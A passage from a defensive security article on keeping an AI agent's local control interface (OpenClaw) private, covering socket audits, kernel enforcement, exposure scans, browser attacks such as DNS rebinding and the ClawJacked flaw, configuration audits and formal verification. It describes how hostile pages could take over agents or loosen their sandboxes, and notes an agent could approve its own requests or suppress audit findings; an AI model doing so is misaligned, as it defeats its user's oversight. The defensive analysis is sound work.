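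The proxy can also weaken authentication. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, an analysis from the security company Bitsight, describes users who put a proxy in front of OpenClaw to get around its limits on remote access. Every request then reached OpenClaw from its own machine, so remote requests appeared to be local. Cruz warns that this could let anyone access an instance without a password.

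The rules in *Network Security* reduce this risk. Proxies often add a header with the original client's address. If a request has such a header but doesn't come from a proxy on the user's trusted list, OpenClaw doesn't treat it as local. But a simple forwarder adds no header, so its traffic can still look like Ana's.

A tunnel carries traffic through a connection between two machines. With an SSH tunnel, Ana logs in to the laptop from another computer, and the SSH server passes her traffic to port 8080. Only people who can log in can use the tunnel. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a study by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports that OpenClaw's documentation recommended this for remote use.

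With a service such as Cloudflare Tunnel, a program on the laptop opens an outgoing connection to Cloudflare, which sends visitors' requests back through it, so the laptop needs no publicly reachable listening socket. Whether strangers can use the agent depends on the access rules in the Cloudflare account, which checking the laptop's sockets cannot reveal.

### Listing the listening sockets

The kernel's list of listening sockets shows the address a server is actually using, which a source rule only predicts. On Linux, `ss -ltn` lists listening TCP sockets with their local addresses and ports, and `lsof` can do the same on macOS. Code Pathfinder recommends this kind of audit alongside its source rule.

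For Ana, a line with 127.0.0.1:8080 or [::1]:8080 is correct. A line with 0.0.0.0:8080, [::]:8080, *:8080 or 192.168.1.20:8080 means the server is not limited to localhost. She has to read every line for that port, since the server may have opened a loopback IPv4 socket and a wildcard IPv6 one. She should also look for other ports that the harness has opened, such as one for a browser relay.

The list avoids most of the uncertainty in source rules, because it doesn't matter whether the address came from an environment variable, a default or a framework. But the list describes only one moment. The agent may start another server a minute later, or the harness may restart with different settings.

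`ss` also lists only the sockets in the network namespace where it runs. Inside Ana's container, it would list the wildcard socket but not the address on which Docker publishes it. On the laptop, it would normally show Docker's published port but not the server's own socket. A reverse proxy appears as a different program on a different port, so Ana has to know that it forwards requests to her agent. Cloudflare's program may not appear at all, because it doesn't need to listen for connections.

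### Connecting from a second machine

Ana can also try to open the page from another computer on the same wireless network. If http://192.168.1.20:8080 shows her agent's page, other machines can reach it. This tests the combined effect of the program, Docker and the firewall, even when that effect would be hard to work out from their settings.

A failed connection is much weaker evidence, because the wireless network may block traffic between its users, as many guest networks do, or the laptop's firewall may drop the request. In either case, the server would still be listening on the wrong address and could become reachable when Ana joins another network or turns the firewall off. She may also have tested only the IPv4 address of a server that listens on IPv6.

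She can rule out some of these explanations with a control. She starts a harmless test server on the wildcard address, using a different port, and tries to open it from the second computer. If she can't, the network or firewall may be blocking both ports, and the first failure is weak evidence that the interface on port 8080 listens only on localhost. If she can, the failure on port 8080 is better evidence, although a firewall may have separate rules for the two ports.

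Another useful test is to connect from the laptop to its own address, 192.168.1.20. The connection fails if the server listens only on loopback. It normally succeeds if the server listens on the wildcard address, even when the wireless network blocks connections between its users' devices. The test can't show whether the firewall would block other machines.

A connection test also has to confirm which program answered. *When IPv6 listeners accept IPv4 connections* (2021) describes an automated test that started a server on IPv6 and connected to it through 127.0.0.1. This usually worked because the IPv6 socket also accepted IPv4. Occasionally, Spotify was using the same port on 127.0.0.1, so the test connected to Spotify instead. Giving the server an IPv4 address too fixed the problem. Ana should check that the page belongs to her agent, and test IPv4 and IPv6 separately.

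Neither a list nor a probe covers the time between tests. Running them every minute shortens that time, but a server could still listen on the wrong address for a few seconds undetected.

### Enforcing the address in the kernel

Keeping the interface on localhost at all times requires the kernel to restrict each attempt to listen. The Linux sandbox features from the previous section are less suited to this than they may seem.

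Landlock's network rules, which Linux introduced in version 6.7, specify a TCP port but not an address. A rule that lets Ana's harness bind to port 8080 therefore allows both 127.0.0.1:8080 and 0.0.0.0:8080. Landlock can still stop the agent's shell commands from binding to any TCP port, which is useful if they don't need to run servers.

A plain seccomp filter can block or allow all bind calls, but it can't allow only those that use loopback addresses. The filter receives the system call's number and argument values. For bind, the address argument is a pointer to where the address is stored in the program's memory, which the filter can't read.

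A seccomp supervisor, like the one in Sandlock, can read the memory but is subject to the same check-to-use race. For bind, it can avoid the race by copying the address, checking the copy and binding the socket itself with that copy.

Other kernel hooks receive the address directly. Linux administrators can use a restricted system called BPF to attach a small program to the bind calls of a group of processes. The kernel first copies the address into its own memory, so the process can't change it after the check. The program can refuse every address except loopback, or replace a wildcard with 127.0.0.1. On macOS, a Seatbelt profile can limit programs to binding to localhost.

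The enforcement has to cover listen calls as well as bind calls, because the kernel assigns the wildcard address to an unbound socket when a program calls listen. It also has to cover sockets that the harness opened before the rules took effect or received from another program.

Running the harness in a private network namespace avoids having to judge the addresses it listens on. A new namespace contains only its own loopback interface, so a server that binds to 0.0.0.0 inside it listens only there. Other machines can't connect, but neither can Ana's browser, so she needs a small forwarding program that listens on the laptop's 127.0.0.1:8080 and passes requests into the namespace, perhaps through a local socket file. The harness also needs a controlled route out to its language model. This setup takes more work, but the check of incoming connections only has to cover the short forwarding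 program instead of the whole harness.

A firewall can add a second barrier by dropping traffic to port 8080 from other machines. It doesn't change the address the server listens on, so a server bound to a wildcard address still breaks the localhost-only guarantee. Docker also adds its own forwarding rules, which can let traffic reach a published port despite a simple host firewall.

### How many interfaces are exposed

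Scans in early 2026 found tens of thousands of OpenClaw instances on the public internet. Censys counted 21,639 on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports a count by the security company SecurityScorecard. In July, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) studied MCP servers on the public internet.

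| Source of the count | Dates in 2026 | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Searched scan data for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", after the project's earlier names | 21,639 OpenClaw instances |
| Bitsight, in Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Scanned port 18789 across the internet daily and counted distinct instances over the whole period | More than 30,000 OpenClaw instances |
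| SecurityScorecard, in SiliconANGLE | Published 9 February | Scanned the internet for control panels and counted unique addresses | 28,663 addresses, later more than 40,000 instances |
| Padilla | 15 to 24 July | Collected addresses from eleven sources and confirmed each server with an MCP exchange | 640 MCP servers |

The three OpenClaw counts measure different things, so they don't form a trend. Censys searched for the old page titles, so it could miss instances that used only the new name. Bitsight checked only the default port, and its total includes instances that were online for a single day. A cumulative total might also count a server more than once if its address changed.

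None of these scans would detect Ana's laptop if it listened on the wildcard address behind an ordinary home router, because the router would block connections from the internet, although other people on her wireless network could still connect. The counts are therefore a poor measure of how many personal computers have a wrongly bound interface. Many of the instances the scans found were on rented cloud servers. Censys placed at least 30% on Alibaba's cloud, though it cautions that its view of the internet may have inflated that share.

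Some of Padilla's 640 servers may be public on purpose, since many people deploy an MCP server on the internet so that others can use it. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later.

### Reachable does not mean unauthenticated

The network guarantee limits who can connect, not what they can do afterwards. Censys found that most of the 21,639 exposed OpenClaw instances still required a token, a secret that works like a password, so it would be wrong to call them all "open".

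A token can still be weak protection. Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as a token. Before the project was renamed from Moltbot to OpenClaw, users could also turn authentication off completely, and Bitsight found that the number of Moltbot instances was still growing.

SecurityScorecard classed 12,812 instances as vulnerable to attacks that could run code on them. SiliconANGLE also reports that 63% of deployments were exploitable. Since 12,812 is 45% of 28,663, that percentage must refer to a different total or a different set of flaws. The classification covers known software flaws and doesn't measure how many instances lacked a password.

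Padilla's headline figure is that 380 of the 414 servers he tested in depth (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard way to grant access to an account. He later calls this the rate of "unauthenticated servers", but some of those servers used other secrets, such as tokens or API keys. His 21 July run gives a better figure, with 106 of 464 servers (23%) letting anyone call their tools without a credential. Even this is probably too high for MCP servers in general, because his method did not confirm servers that answered the first exchange with an authentication error.

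### Whether OpenClaw was exposed by default

Sources disagree about which network interfaces OpenClaw's control interface listens on by default. SiliconANGLE's article on the SecurityScorecard report says that OpenClaw binds it to all of them "out of the box", while Censys says that it listens locally. It is therefore unclear whether the owners of the exposed instances had changed a setting or simply installed the program.

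Censys's account is better supported. The advice to use an SSH tunnel for remote access makes sense for a program that listens only on loopback. Cruz describes a setup process that asked users where the gateway should listen, with options including loopback, the local network and Tailscale. He attributes the exposure to people who chose convenience over the local-only setting. *Network Security* also gives loopback as the default, although it may describe a later version.

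None of these sources is the project's own code or documentation from January 2026, so they don't settle the question. SecurityScorecard's claim could also be true of only some installations, because someone who prepares a container or a ready-made cloud server can choose the wildcard address before the user starts the program.

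## Who can still reach a localhost-only interface

Suppose Ana's agent passes every check so far and accepts connections only on 127.0.0.1:8080. Each connection then starts on her laptop, but the server can't use that to identify who caused it, because the scripts of every web page she opens also run there, in her browser.

A localhost-only interface can still receive instructions from someone other than its user in four ways. A web page in the user's browser can send them directly, or through a domain name that later resolves to the user's own machine. A reverse proxy can forward them from another computer. Other accounts or programs on the user's machine can connect to the port.

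### What the same-origin policy blocks

A browser identifies a page's source by its origin, which is the page's scheme, host and port. Ana's control page has the origin http://localhost:8080. Under the same-origin policy, scripts from one origin generally can't read data from another, so a recipe site in another tab can't read her conversation with the agent.

The same-origin policy restricts sending much less than reading. A script on the recipe site can send certain requests to port 8080, and the browser delivers them but doesn't let the script read the reply. If a request contained an instruction, the agent may already be carrying it out. This attack is called cross-site request forgery. MDN's *Local network access* gives the example of web pages that change a home router's settings, which is easier because many people never change the router's default password.

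If a script tries to send data labelled as JSON, add an unusual header or use a method such as DELETE, the browser first sends a "preflight" request to check whether the server allows this from the script's origin. It sends the real request only if the reply allows it. But this protects Ana only if her harness requires one of those features. If the harness also accepts the same instruction as an ordinary form submission, any page can send it without a preflight.

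Many agent interfaces use WebSockets, connections that stay open so that both sides can send messages at any time. The same-origin policy doesn't cover them, so a page can open a WebSocket to another origin and read the replies. The browser sends the page's origin in an Origin header, which the page's script can't change. The server has to compare that header with a list of accepted origins and refuse the connection if none matches.

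### ClawJacked

In February 2026, the security company Oasis Security disclosed a flaw in OpenClaw that it named ClawJacked. OpenClaw's gateway used a WebSocket and listened on loopback by default. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the flaw to the assumption that local connections are trustworthy. The project's advisory, OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), lists three causes, all fixed in version 2026.2.25.

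| Cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| The gateway didn't check the Origin header for some types of client | Check it for all browser clients that connect directly |
| Wrong passwords from loopback didn't count towards the limit on failed logins | Apply the limit to browser connections, including those from loopback |
| The gateway could approve a new local device without asking the user | Stop doing this for browser clients other than the control page |

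In Oasis's tests, a script in a browser could try hundreds of passwords per second, and the gateway didn't log the failed attempts. At 500 guesses per second, trying 100,000 common passwords takes a little over three minutes. A limit of ten guesses per minute would increase that to about a week. Guessing a random 128-bit token at 500 guesses per second would take more than 10²⁷ years on average, so such a token would be safe even without a limit.

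Oasis says that any website could take over a developer's agent. The advisory is more exact, calling the flaw "serious, but conditional" because the gateway had to use a password instead of a token, and the attacker had to guess it. But many people choose passwords that are easy to guess, so the condition isn't very reassuring.

The harness should reject unknown origins before it counts wrong passwords. Otherwise, a hostile page could use up the allowed attempts and lock Ana out.

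### OpenClaw's token leak

OpenClaw had fixed a different flaw, CVE-2026-25253, a few weeks earlier. It let an attacker get the token without guessing. According to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the control page took the gateway's address from a parameter in its own URL without validating it, then automatically connected and sent the stored token. A crafted link could therefore make Ana's browser send her token to an attacker's server.

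The attacker could use the token to connect to the gateway, change its sandbox and tool settings, and run code on the machine. Binding to loopback didn't prevent this because the attacker could connect through the victim's browser. OpenClaw fixed this by making the user confirm a new gateway address before the page connects to it. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) dates the fixed version, 2026.1.29, to 30 January.

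Some later accounts confuse the two flaws. Rootshell (2026), for example, describes ClawJacked but numbers it CVE-2026-25253. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-32025* (2026), has the correct number and links to the ClawJacked advisory. A user who looked up the wrong number might install version 2026.1.29 and believe that it fixed ClawJacked.

### MCP Inspector and MLflow

MCP Inspector is a tool for testing MCP servers. It has a client, where the developer works, and a proxy that can start local programs for the client. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) says that versions before 0.14.1 had no authentication between the two, so anyone who could get a request to the proxy could make it run commands. The advisory rates the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10.

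A loopback address isn't enough to protect the proxy, because a page in the developer's browser can also send it requests from the same machine. The fix is to make the proxy require a secret that only the real client has.

MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning projects, had a related flaw in an assistant that can pass work to Claude Code. The assistant was meant to accept only loopback connections. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-2611* (2026), version 3.9.0 didn't properly validate where requests came from, so a malicious page could send requests to the assistant through the user's browser. The page could change the assistant's settings to give it full access, then have Claude Code run commands. OSV's *CVE-2026-2611* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.6.

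In this case the connection met the loopback restriction because the browser was running on the user's machine. The fix for this class of problem is to check the origin of every request that can change a setting or start an action.

In both the MLflow case and OpenClaw's token leak, the attacker could loosen the limits on the agent before using it. If Ana can turn off her agent's sandbox from the agent's web page, then keeping the agent inside its permitted files also depends on the security of that page. A safer harness would let the page tighten the limits but require a change outside the browser to loosen them.

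### DNS rebinding

A browser looks up a website's numeric address through the Domain Name System (DNS), and whoever owns the name controls the answer. In DNS rebinding, the owner first points the name to their own server, which supplies a page, and later points it to 127.0.0.1. The page's next request to that name goes to Ana's laptop.

The same-origin policy doesn't stop this, because an origin includes the host's name but not its IP address. The browser therefore treats the page and the local server as one origin, so the page can read the server's replies as well as send it requests.

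Browsers put the hostname they used in the Host header, so in a DNS rebinding attack the harness receives something like rebind.example:8080 instead of localhost:8080. It can stop the attack by accepting only a short list of hosts, such as localhost:8080, 127.0.0.1:8080 and [::1]:8080. It has to compare the whole value, because a search for the text "localhost" would also accept localhost.example, just as a prefix test on paths accepts project-old.

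Checking only the Origin header isn't quite enough, because browsers leave it out of some requests to a page's own origin. Some servers also accept any Origin header that matches the Host header. After DNS rebinding, both contain the attacker's name, so they match. The server should compare each header with a fixed list of allowed values.

### Remote visitors who look local

Bitsight's analysis of OpenClaw showed that visitors who come through a reverse proxy can look local and may get in without a password. A Host check may not stop them, because many proxies replace the visitor's Host header with the local server's address. An Origin check stops visitors who use an ordinary browser at an unlisted web address, but a program can set that header to any value. The reliable fix is to require the token from every client, including local ones, and preferably to have the proxy authenticate visitors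 too.

### Other users and programs on the same computer

All the accounts on a computer normally share its loopback interface. If Ana's brother has an account on her laptop, his programs can connect to 127.0.0.1:8080 while her agent is running. File permissions don't prevent this, because a network port has no owner or access list as a file does. Requiring a token can block his programs if the token is stored in a file only Ana's account can read.

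A token gives less protection against programs running under Ana's own account, including any that the agent starts, because they can usually read the file that holds it. If the agent can read the token and connect to port 8080, it could approve its own requests or loosen its own limits. The token therefore has to stay outside the permitted area, and the sandbox should block the agent's commands from connecting to that port.

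A program on the laptop can also obtain a secret by listening on a local port. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) describes a third OpenClaw flaw, published in July, in which the model could choose a loopback address and OpenClaw would send its gateway credentials there. The wrong program may be listening at a loopback address, so the harness should send credentials only to an address its user has configured.

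Login cookies can also reach other local servers, because browsers don't separate cookies by port. If Ana's harness stores her login in a cookie for localhost:8080, the browser will send it to a server on localhost:3000 too. That server could be a preview of the website her agent is building, written by the agent. The control page can avoid this by keeping the login token in its own origin's storage and adding it to each request.

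### The browser's permission prompt

Some browsers have recently started to ask for the user's permission before a website contacts the user's own machine or local network. The feature, called Local Network Access, sorts addresses into public, local and loopback. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) for WebTransport, a newer type of browser connection, defines a local network request as one from a public site to a local or loopback address, or from a local site to a loopback address. According to MDN, pages without a secure connection can't get permission for such requests.

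Coverage varies by browser and by type of connection.

| Browser | Ordinary requests | WebSockets |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Asks since version 142 | Asks since version 147, April 2026 |
| Edge | Asks since version 143 | Not covered at first; Microsoft planned to add them |
| Firefox for desktop | Asks all users since version 153, July 2026 | Asks since version 154, August 2026 |
| Safari | No prompt as of July 2026 | No prompt as of July 2026 |

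The gap for WebSockets mattered because ClawJacked used a WebSocket. Chromium's developers planned the change for Chrome on desktop and Android, but not for WebView, which Android apps use to display web pages (*Intent to Ship* for WebSockets, 2026). QZ, whose printing program relies on such connections, confirms that Chrome 147 shows a prompt for them. WebSocket connections to local addresses made up roughly 0.1% in Chromium's usage statistics, so most people should rarely see this prompt.

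Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes a rollout of Firefox's Local Network Access (LNA) restrictions across desktop versions 151 to 153, with Android to follow. Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) say that version 153 turned the restrictions on for all users. A Mozilla developer, smayya, in *[LNA] Enable LNA Restrictions for Websockets*, extended them to WebSockets for version 154 but left the WebTransport tests disabled.

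In July, Gower (2026) was still adding the basic check to WebKit, the engine behind Safari, and noted that no native prompt existed (*Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*). A year earlier, a commenter on WebKit's bug tracker had warned that a recent change, which let secure pages send ordinary requests to localhost, made it easier for websites to pass identifiers to apps on the same device. Ana's harness therefore can't rely on her browser to show a permission prompt.

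Even in Chrome, the prompt leaves gaps. It shows the website's name and the request "Access other apps and services on this device", but doesn't name the app. If Ana lets her bank's site contact a signing program, that permission also lets the site contact her agent's port. A page from localhost:3000 can contact localhost:8080 without any prompt, because both addresses are loopback. The prompt also wouldn't have stopped OpenClaw's token from leaving the machine, because the control page sent it from a local address to a public one.

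The prompt should help against DNS rebinding because the browser applies the rule to the IP address as well as the name. It doesn't block access through reverse proxies or from other programs on the laptop.

### What each defence stops

None of these defences covers all four routes by itself.

| Defence | Web page | DNS rebinding | Reverse proxy | Other local users and programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
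| Long random token, required from every client | Stops it, unless the token leaks or the browser adds it automatically | Stops it, unless the token leaks | Stops visitors without the token | Stops programs that can't read the token |
| Origin header on a fixed list | Stops requests from other origins | Stops requests that include the header | Stops only browsers at unlisted addresses | No protection, since a program can forge the header |
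| Host header on a fixed list | No protection, since the browser sends the correct host | Stops it | Often none, since the proxy may replace the header | No protection |
| Limit on failed logins, with no local exemption | Slows guessing | Slows guessing | Slows guessing | Slows guessing |
| Browser's permission prompt | Asks the user, in browsers that have it | Should ask or block | No protection | No protection |

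The token covers the most routes, but OpenClaw's leak is a good reason not to rely on it alone. If the server also checks origins, a web page with a stolen token still can't use it through Ana's browser. The two header checks need only a few lines of code and don't interrupt the user.

### A stronger rule for the interface

A verifier for Ana's interface should therefore test more than the address:

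The interface guarantee is that every socket serving the interface has a loopback local address, and that the server carries out an instruction or returns private data only if the request contains a valid secret, its Host header is on a fixed list, and its Origin header, if present, is on a fixed list.

The words "if it has one" let command-line programs use the interface. They normally send no Origin header, so the server has to identify them by the secret. The rule makes no exception for local clients, because that exception made ClawJacked possible. A second rule must cover outgoing connections, requiring the control page and the harness to send the secret only to the interface itself. Without it, the secret could leak as OpenClaw's token did, even if the server followed the first rule.

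The verifier has to test each condition while the others are met. If it sends a request with no token and a foreign origin, the server may refuse it just because the token is missing. Only a request with a valid token, the correct host and a foreign origin shows whether the server checks origins.

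## Auditing settings and model-checking the design

Settings largely determine whether Ana's interface listens on loopback, requires a secret and checks origins, and which folders a sandbox exposes to her agent. A program can therefore check the settings for known mistakes before the agent starts. OpenClaw includes such a program, which users run with `openclaw security audit`. Its rules cover parts of both the file and network guarantees.

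Such an audit finds only the mistakes that its developers thought to list. Model checking and formal proof can cover every case, but only in a description of the system, which the running program may not match.

### How the audit turns settings into findings

OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists more than 100 possible findings. Each has an identifier, a severity (info, warning or critical) and usually the setting to change. A plain audit reads settings and files without loading plugins or contacting the running server, so it is a static check. The rule for an exposed server, for example, combines two facts:

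> Report `gateway.bind_no_auth` if the gateway accepts connections from beyond loopback and requires no shared secret.

Five rules matter most for Ana. One concerns skills, which are folders of instructions an agent can load for a particular kind of task.

| Finding | When the audit reports it | Severity | What the rule doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gateway.bind_no_auth` | The gateway listens beyond loopback without a secret | Critical | The same address with a secret |
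| `gateway.loopback_no_auth` | The gateway listens on loopback without a secret | Critical | Weak secrets, which have their own rules |
| `sandbox.dangerous_bind_mount` | The sandbox exposes a system folder, stored credentials or Docker's socket | Critical | Other private folders |
| `skills.workspace.symlink_escape` | A skill file in the agent's workspace leads outside it through a link | Warning | Links to anything other than skill files |
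| `tools.exec.fs_tools_disabled_but_exec_enabled` | The tools for writing files are off, but the shell is on and no sandbox limits it | Warning | Reading |

The first rule is weaker than Ana's network guarantee. If her gateway listened on the wireless network but required a long token, the rule wouldn't match, and the catalogue lists no finding for a network address alone. That makes sense for people who want to reach their agent from another machine, but Ana could get a clean report while her gateway listens on the wrong address.

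The second rule is stricter than the network guarantee because it flags even a server that only her own laptop can reach. OpenClaw's stated reason is reverse proxies. Hostile web pages and other local programs are further reasons, so the rule fits the stronger guarantee for the interface.

### Settings that are wrong only in combination

A user who turns off the tools for writing and editing files probably wants an agent that can't change anything. If the shell is still on, the agent looks read-only but can change files through the shell. Each setting is ordinary on its own, so a rule that checked them one at a time would miss the problem. The audit also has to check for a sandbox, because one with a read-only workspace would block changes made through the shell.

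If Ana turned the writing tools back on, this rule's finding would disappear, even though her agent would have more ways to change files. The rule checks for settings that give a false impression of safety and doesn't measure how much access the agent has. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* therefore groups it with other kinds of "drift", where the settings do something other than what they appear to do.

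xrails, an open-source program that checks settings for Claude Code, Codex CLI, OpenClaw and MCP servers, takes combinations further. It parses each settings file and converts the contents into facts, such as "approval prompts are off". Its rules then refer to these facts instead of searching the text. One rule reports a possible leak only if all of these hold:

- The project contains a file that appears to hold secrets.
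- The agent can read it.
- The agent can send data over the network.
- The agent doesn't have to ask for approval.

Many working setups meet one or two of these conditions, so separate critical warnings for each would mostly be noise. But the first two are enough to break Ana's file guarantee if she has excluded the secret file from the permitted area.

xrails also covers the reading case that OpenClaw's shell rule omits. It reports a configuration that treats the workspace as a boundary while the sandbox is off. None of its 40 rules concerns the address on which a server listens, so it can't replace OpenClaw's audit for the network guarantee.

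It is hard to write a complete set of rules for combinations of settings. Forty on/off settings form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and somebody has to notice that a combination is dangerous before writing a rule for it.

### Auditing Ana's configuration

Suppose Ana wants OpenClaw to review her project without changing it. She turns off the writing tools but leaves the shell on and the sandbox off. She lets the gateway listen on her local network so she can open it on her phone, and she doesn't require authentication. One skill file in the workspace is a link to her archive folder.

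| Audit | What the audit finds in the settings | Finding | Ana's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Local network address, no authentication | `gateway.bind_no_auth` | Listen only on loopback |
| First | Writing tools off, shell on, no sandbox | `tools.exec.fs_tools_disabled_but_exec_enabled` | Turn on the sandbox with a read-only workspace |
| First | Skill file that links to /home/ana/archive | `skills.workspace.symlink_escape` | Replace the link with a copy |
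| Second | Loopback address, still no authentication | `gateway.loopback_no_auth` | Require a long random token |
| Second | SSH folder mounted in the sandbox | `sandbox.dangerous_bind_mount` | Remove the mount |

The first audit would also report related problems, such as the control page's missing list of accepted origins. The SSH mount appears only in the second audit because Ana added it after the sandbox stopped Git from using her key. Repairs often create new problems like this, so she has to rerun the audit after each change.

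The audit's `--fix` option wouldn't have made any of these repairs. According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, it tightens file permissions and restricts open group chats, but doesn't change network addresses, authentication or tools. That limit is reasonable because a program can't determine whether Ana still needs to open the page on her phone.

Even if the third audit is clean, Ana doesn't know that her agent can read only permitted files, because she never specified which files those are. The mount rule checks mounts against its own list of dangerous paths. If she mounted /home/ana/taxes in the sandbox, the rule would probably accept it, since a folder of tax returns is neither a system folder nor a usual place for credentials. A check of the file guarantee would need her permitted area as an input.

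The report also describes the settings rather than the running gateway, which someone may have started with options that override the file. OpenClaw acknowledges one such case. If a user supplies the gateway's password only at start-up, the audit can't check whether another part of the program reuses it unless whoever runs the audit passes the same password as an option. The code that interprets a setting may also be wrong even when the setting is correct, as it was when OpenClaw's browser relay treated wildcard addresses as loopback.

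### What the audit can skip

OpenClaw's developers document several cases in which the audit examines less than a user might assume.

The scans of plugin and skill code and a live check of the gateway run only with the `--deep` option. The code scans examine up to 500 source files per plugin or skill and skip files larger than 1 MiB. They start with the files that a plugin declares as its entry points, but at least 300 files in an 800-file plugin would go unscanned. The plain audit searches for skill files that link outside the workspace and stops after 2,000 skill files or 40,000 folder visits.

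When a scan stops early, the audit adds a `scan_truncated` warning. According to OpenClaw, this warning means that some files went unchecked, not that the scan found dangerous code. Ana should therefore treat the check as unfinished, even if the rest of the report is clean.

A setting may refer to a secret token stored elsewhere instead of containing it. If the audit can't retrieve the token, it adds a diagnostic message and continues, but it can't check whether the token is blank or too short.

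Users can also suppress findings they have decided to accept. The audit removes these from its main list and summary but keeps them in a separate list in the machine-readable report. It also adds a notice that suppressions are active, and users can't suppress this notice. The notice matters because an agent with a shell might add a suppression itself. According to OpenClaw, shell commands that do this go through the ordinary approval process for the shell, and inspecting their text does not protect the settings file. In xrails, each suppression can have an expiry date, after which the finding returns. This is useful because people tend to forget why they accepted a risk.

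### Exploring every state of a design

Model checking can find dangerous combinations without the designer listing them in advance. The designer describes the system as a set of variables, their starting values, and the transitions that can change those values. A state is one assignment of values to all the variables. The checker follows transitions from the initial states to every reachable state and tests a rule in each one. If a state breaks the rule, the checker prints a counterexample, which is the sequence of steps that led to that state.

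A small invented model of Ana's gateway has three variables: the address (loopback or network), authentication (on or off) and a stranger (outside, connected or in control). These allow 12 combinations. The model starts with a loopback address, authentication on and the stranger outside. It has three kinds of transition:

1. Ana changes the address or turns authentication on or off, but the gateway refuses any change that would combine a network address with no authentication.
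2. If the address is network, a stranger who is outside can connect.
3. If authentication is off, a connected stranger can take control.

The rule is that the stranger is never in control. Since the gateway refuses the one dangerous combination of settings, the design seems safe. But a model checker would find this counterexample:

1. Ana changes the address to network, with authentication on.
2. The stranger connects but can't give instructions.
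3. Ana changes the address back to loopback. The existing connection stays open.
4. Ana turns authentication off, which the gateway allows because the address is loopback.
5. The stranger takes control through the old connection.

The settings never combine a network address with no authentication, so `gateway.bind_no_auth` would never appear. The fault is in the order of events. One fix is to close every connection whenever a setting changes. The model can then reach only four states, and the stranger isn't in control in any of them.

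### OpenClaw's TLA+ models

OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* describes TLA+ models of several parts of the program. TLA+ is a language for specifying systems as states and transitions, and a program called TLC explores the models.

The models' claim about gateway exposure is that listening beyond loopback without authentication can make a remote takeover possible, and that a token or password blocks attackers who don't have it, under the model's assumptions. Two versions of the model should pass. A third contains a deliberate fault, and TLC must find a counterexample in it.

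The faulty version tests the check itself. A model can pass because it contains a mistake. For example, if its transitions never let the stranger connect, the rule holds in every state because no attack ever occurs. If TLC finds the planted fault, the model can represent that attack and the rule can detect it, but the model could still miss other faults.

Two other models cover pairing, which gives a new contact permission to message the agent. OpenClaw limits the number of pending requests. Suppose the limit is three and two requests are waiting. If two more arrive together, the program may check the count for both before adding either, and end up with four. The faulty model counts and adds in separate steps, so it should produce this error, while the correct model does both in one step. Ordinary tests can easily miss such errors because the errors depend on exact timing, but a model checker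 tries every order of events.

The developers are frank about the limits of these models:

- TLC covers only a finite set of states, so a model with two clients might miss an error that needs three.
- Some claims assume that the user has deployed and configured OpenClaw correctly.
- The models are separate from OpenClaw's TypeScript code, so the code can change while the models stay the same.
- OpenClaw's automated build doesn't run the models, so nothing warns the developers when the two diverge.

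The repository that held the models is also no longer publicly reachable, so the results are weak evidence for anyone outside the project, who can't repeat them or check what the models include.

Even a public, up-to-date model can miss errors below its level of detail. A model that represents addresses only as "loopback" or "network" can't represent code that mistakes 0.0.0.0 for loopback. None of the claims OpenClaw lists is about keeping file access inside a folder, so the models offer no support for Ana's file guarantee.

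### Soteria and verified plans

One way to bring proof closer to an agent's actions is to verify what it intends to do for each task. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, present a system in which a language model first writes a plan in a small, restricted language. The plan consists of states, each with at most one tool call per branch, and conditions that determine which state comes next. Dafny, an automated program verifier, then tries to prove three properties:

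- Every tool call meets the conditions that the tool places on its inputs.
- The plan can't get stuck before it reaches an end state.
- Every possible run of the plan follows the policy.

In one example, an airline's policy requires an agent to check, before cancelling a reservation, that none of the flights has been flown. If a plan omits this check, Soteria rejects it before any tool runs and gives the model an explanation so that it can repair the plan.

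Proving that a plan complies with the policy doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the plan, so Soteria also has a monitor that checks each proposed call against the policy and blocks violations. On 50 airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 74% of runs followed every rule when the agent had an unverified plan, 80% when Soteria verified its plans, and 100% when Soteria also used the monitor. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 54%, 58% and 100%.

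Soteria had no violations over 207 tasks and four models. This is less surprising because the monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations, and it doesn't show that the rules were right. Language models drafted the rules and the researchers reviewed them, but the researchers still had to correct some and add missing ones when they audited the results.

The rules are also the main reason Soteria, as tested, doesn't establish Ana's file guarantee. In the tests with files and terminals, the file rules mostly concerned the order of calls, such as listing a folder before deleting a file in it, and none required a path to be inside a permitted folder. The terminal rules searched for fragments of text. One blocked any command containing both "rm" and an extension such as ".csv". Taken literally, it would block `python3 transform.py sales.csv`, because "transform"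 ends in "rm".

He and colleagues could add a rule requiring every file tool to receive a path in Ana's project. The proof would then depend on the tool's contract, a description of what the tool requires and does. If the contract described the tool as staying inside the project but the tool followed a link to Ana's SSH key, the plan would pass and the agent would still read the key. Soteria checks a tool's results against its contract, but a file's contents don't show where the file came from. The shell is even harder to check because no short contract can describe what every script will read. A user therefore has to trust the rules and contracts, as well as Dafny, the translation into Dafny's language and the monitor.

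### WaVe and a verified runtime

WaVe uses proof to check the code that opens files. WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs that confines each program to its own region of memory. To use files or the network, the program must call a runtime, which checks the request and passes it to the operating system. An error in the runtime can let the program escape its sandbox.

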